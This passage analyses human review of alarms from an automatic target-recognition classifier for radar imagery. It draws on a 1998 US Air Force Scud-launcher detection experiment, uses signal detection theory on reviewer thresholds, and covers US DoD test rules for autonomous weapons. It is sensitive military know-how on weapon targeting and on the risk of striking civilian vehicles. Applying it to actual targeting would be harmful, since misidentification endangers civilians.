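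*Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) reports a US Air Force experiment with ten people, most of them with experience as military aircrew. They searched simulated radar images for a mobile launcher carrying a Scud missile, in scenes with up to three M548 cargo carriers as confusers. Each person judged 1,560 images. On average, they found the launcher in 93% of the images that contained it, and the false-alarm rate was 4%. Extra confusers didn't reduce their accuracy, though two or three slowed their decisions.

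Suppose reviewers with those rates checked the alarms from the classifier with a Pd of 0.65 and a Pfa of 0.10. If we treat the rates per image as rates per object, the combined Pd would be 0.65 × 0.93 = 0.60, and the combined Pfa would be 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004. With a hundred confusers per target, the share of correct alarms would rise from 6% to 60%.

That is probably far too optimistic. See and colleagues concluded that the M548 was not a very confusing vehicle. It is about 6 m long and has tracks, while the launcher is about 13 m long and has wheels. The confusers that reach a reviewer are also unusual, because the classifier has already mistaken them for targets. If they look like targets to people too, and the reviewer accepts 40% of them instead of 4%, only 13% of the final alarms are correct.

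People struggle to tell similar vehicles apart. See and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Kane and others in which 18 tank gunners identified 15 military vehicles in close-range infrared images. When the gunners named a vehicle, they were right only 55% of the time, and most of their mistakes involved similar vehicles. The figure doesn't carry over to radar alarms because this was a naming task in infrared, but it shows that people with military experience can still confuse similar vehicles.

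The share of false alarms may affect the reviewer. In the launcher experiment, 77% of the images (120 of every 156) contained the target. The experiment provides no direct evidence of how well people review images when that share is only 6%, as in the earlier example.

Signal detection theory, which See and colleagues used to analyse their results, gives a reason to expect more missed targets. It treats each decision as a comparison between the evidence in an image and a personal threshold. The average gap between target and non-target evidence in the experiment was 3.4 standard deviations. If the evidence is normally distributed, a reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should use the threshold

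3.4 / 2 + ln(non-targets / targets) / 3.4,

measured from the non-target average. With 77% targets, this reviewer misses 2% of them. With 6% targets, the best threshold is much stricter, and the reviewer misses 19%. These misses involve no tiredness or carelessness. They come from sensibly doubting each alarm when most alarms are wrong. A reviewer who considers a missed target worse than a false alarm should use a looser threshold, but will then pass more confusers.

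Boredom and distrust could lower performance further, and reviewers under time pressure might approve alarms without properly checking them. A test of human review should therefore use the classifier's own alarms, with real targets and false alarms in the proportion expected in use, and run long enough for these effects to appear. People in the launcher experiment took about five seconds per image, even though the scenes were simple simulations. At that rate, reviewing 16 alarms for every real target would take over a minute per target.

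Reviewers who see only alarms also can't recover the 35% of targets that the classifier rejected. Showing them the rejected objects too would fix this, but with a hundred confusers per target, they would have to check about nine times as many images.

### Official test requirements

US rules require testing of weapons with autonomous functions but leave much of this detail to the tester. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Part of its authority comes from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version of that directive calls for realistic testing and for designs that reduce the risk of using force against unintended targets. Accepting a civilian truck as a tank could lead to such a use of force, but the directive sets no maximum Pfa and prescribes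 no list of confusers.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and a second guidebook (Department of Defense, 2025) covers autonomous systems. Neither is binding. The manual's stated purpose is general and doesn't single out unknown or civilian objects, so a tester should check how the detailed procedures and the system's own requirements treat them.

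A requirement written only in terms of Pfa can miss what the user needs. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, makes the general point that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. The user's need can be converted into a limit on Pfa once the user states r, the expected number of confusers per target. If at least half the alarms must be correct, Pfa can be no higher than Pd / r. With a Pd of 0.65, that allows a Pfa of 6.5% at ten confusers per target, but only 0.65% at a hundred. Showing with 95% confidence that Pfa is no higher than 0.65% would take about 460 independent confusers with no false alarms.
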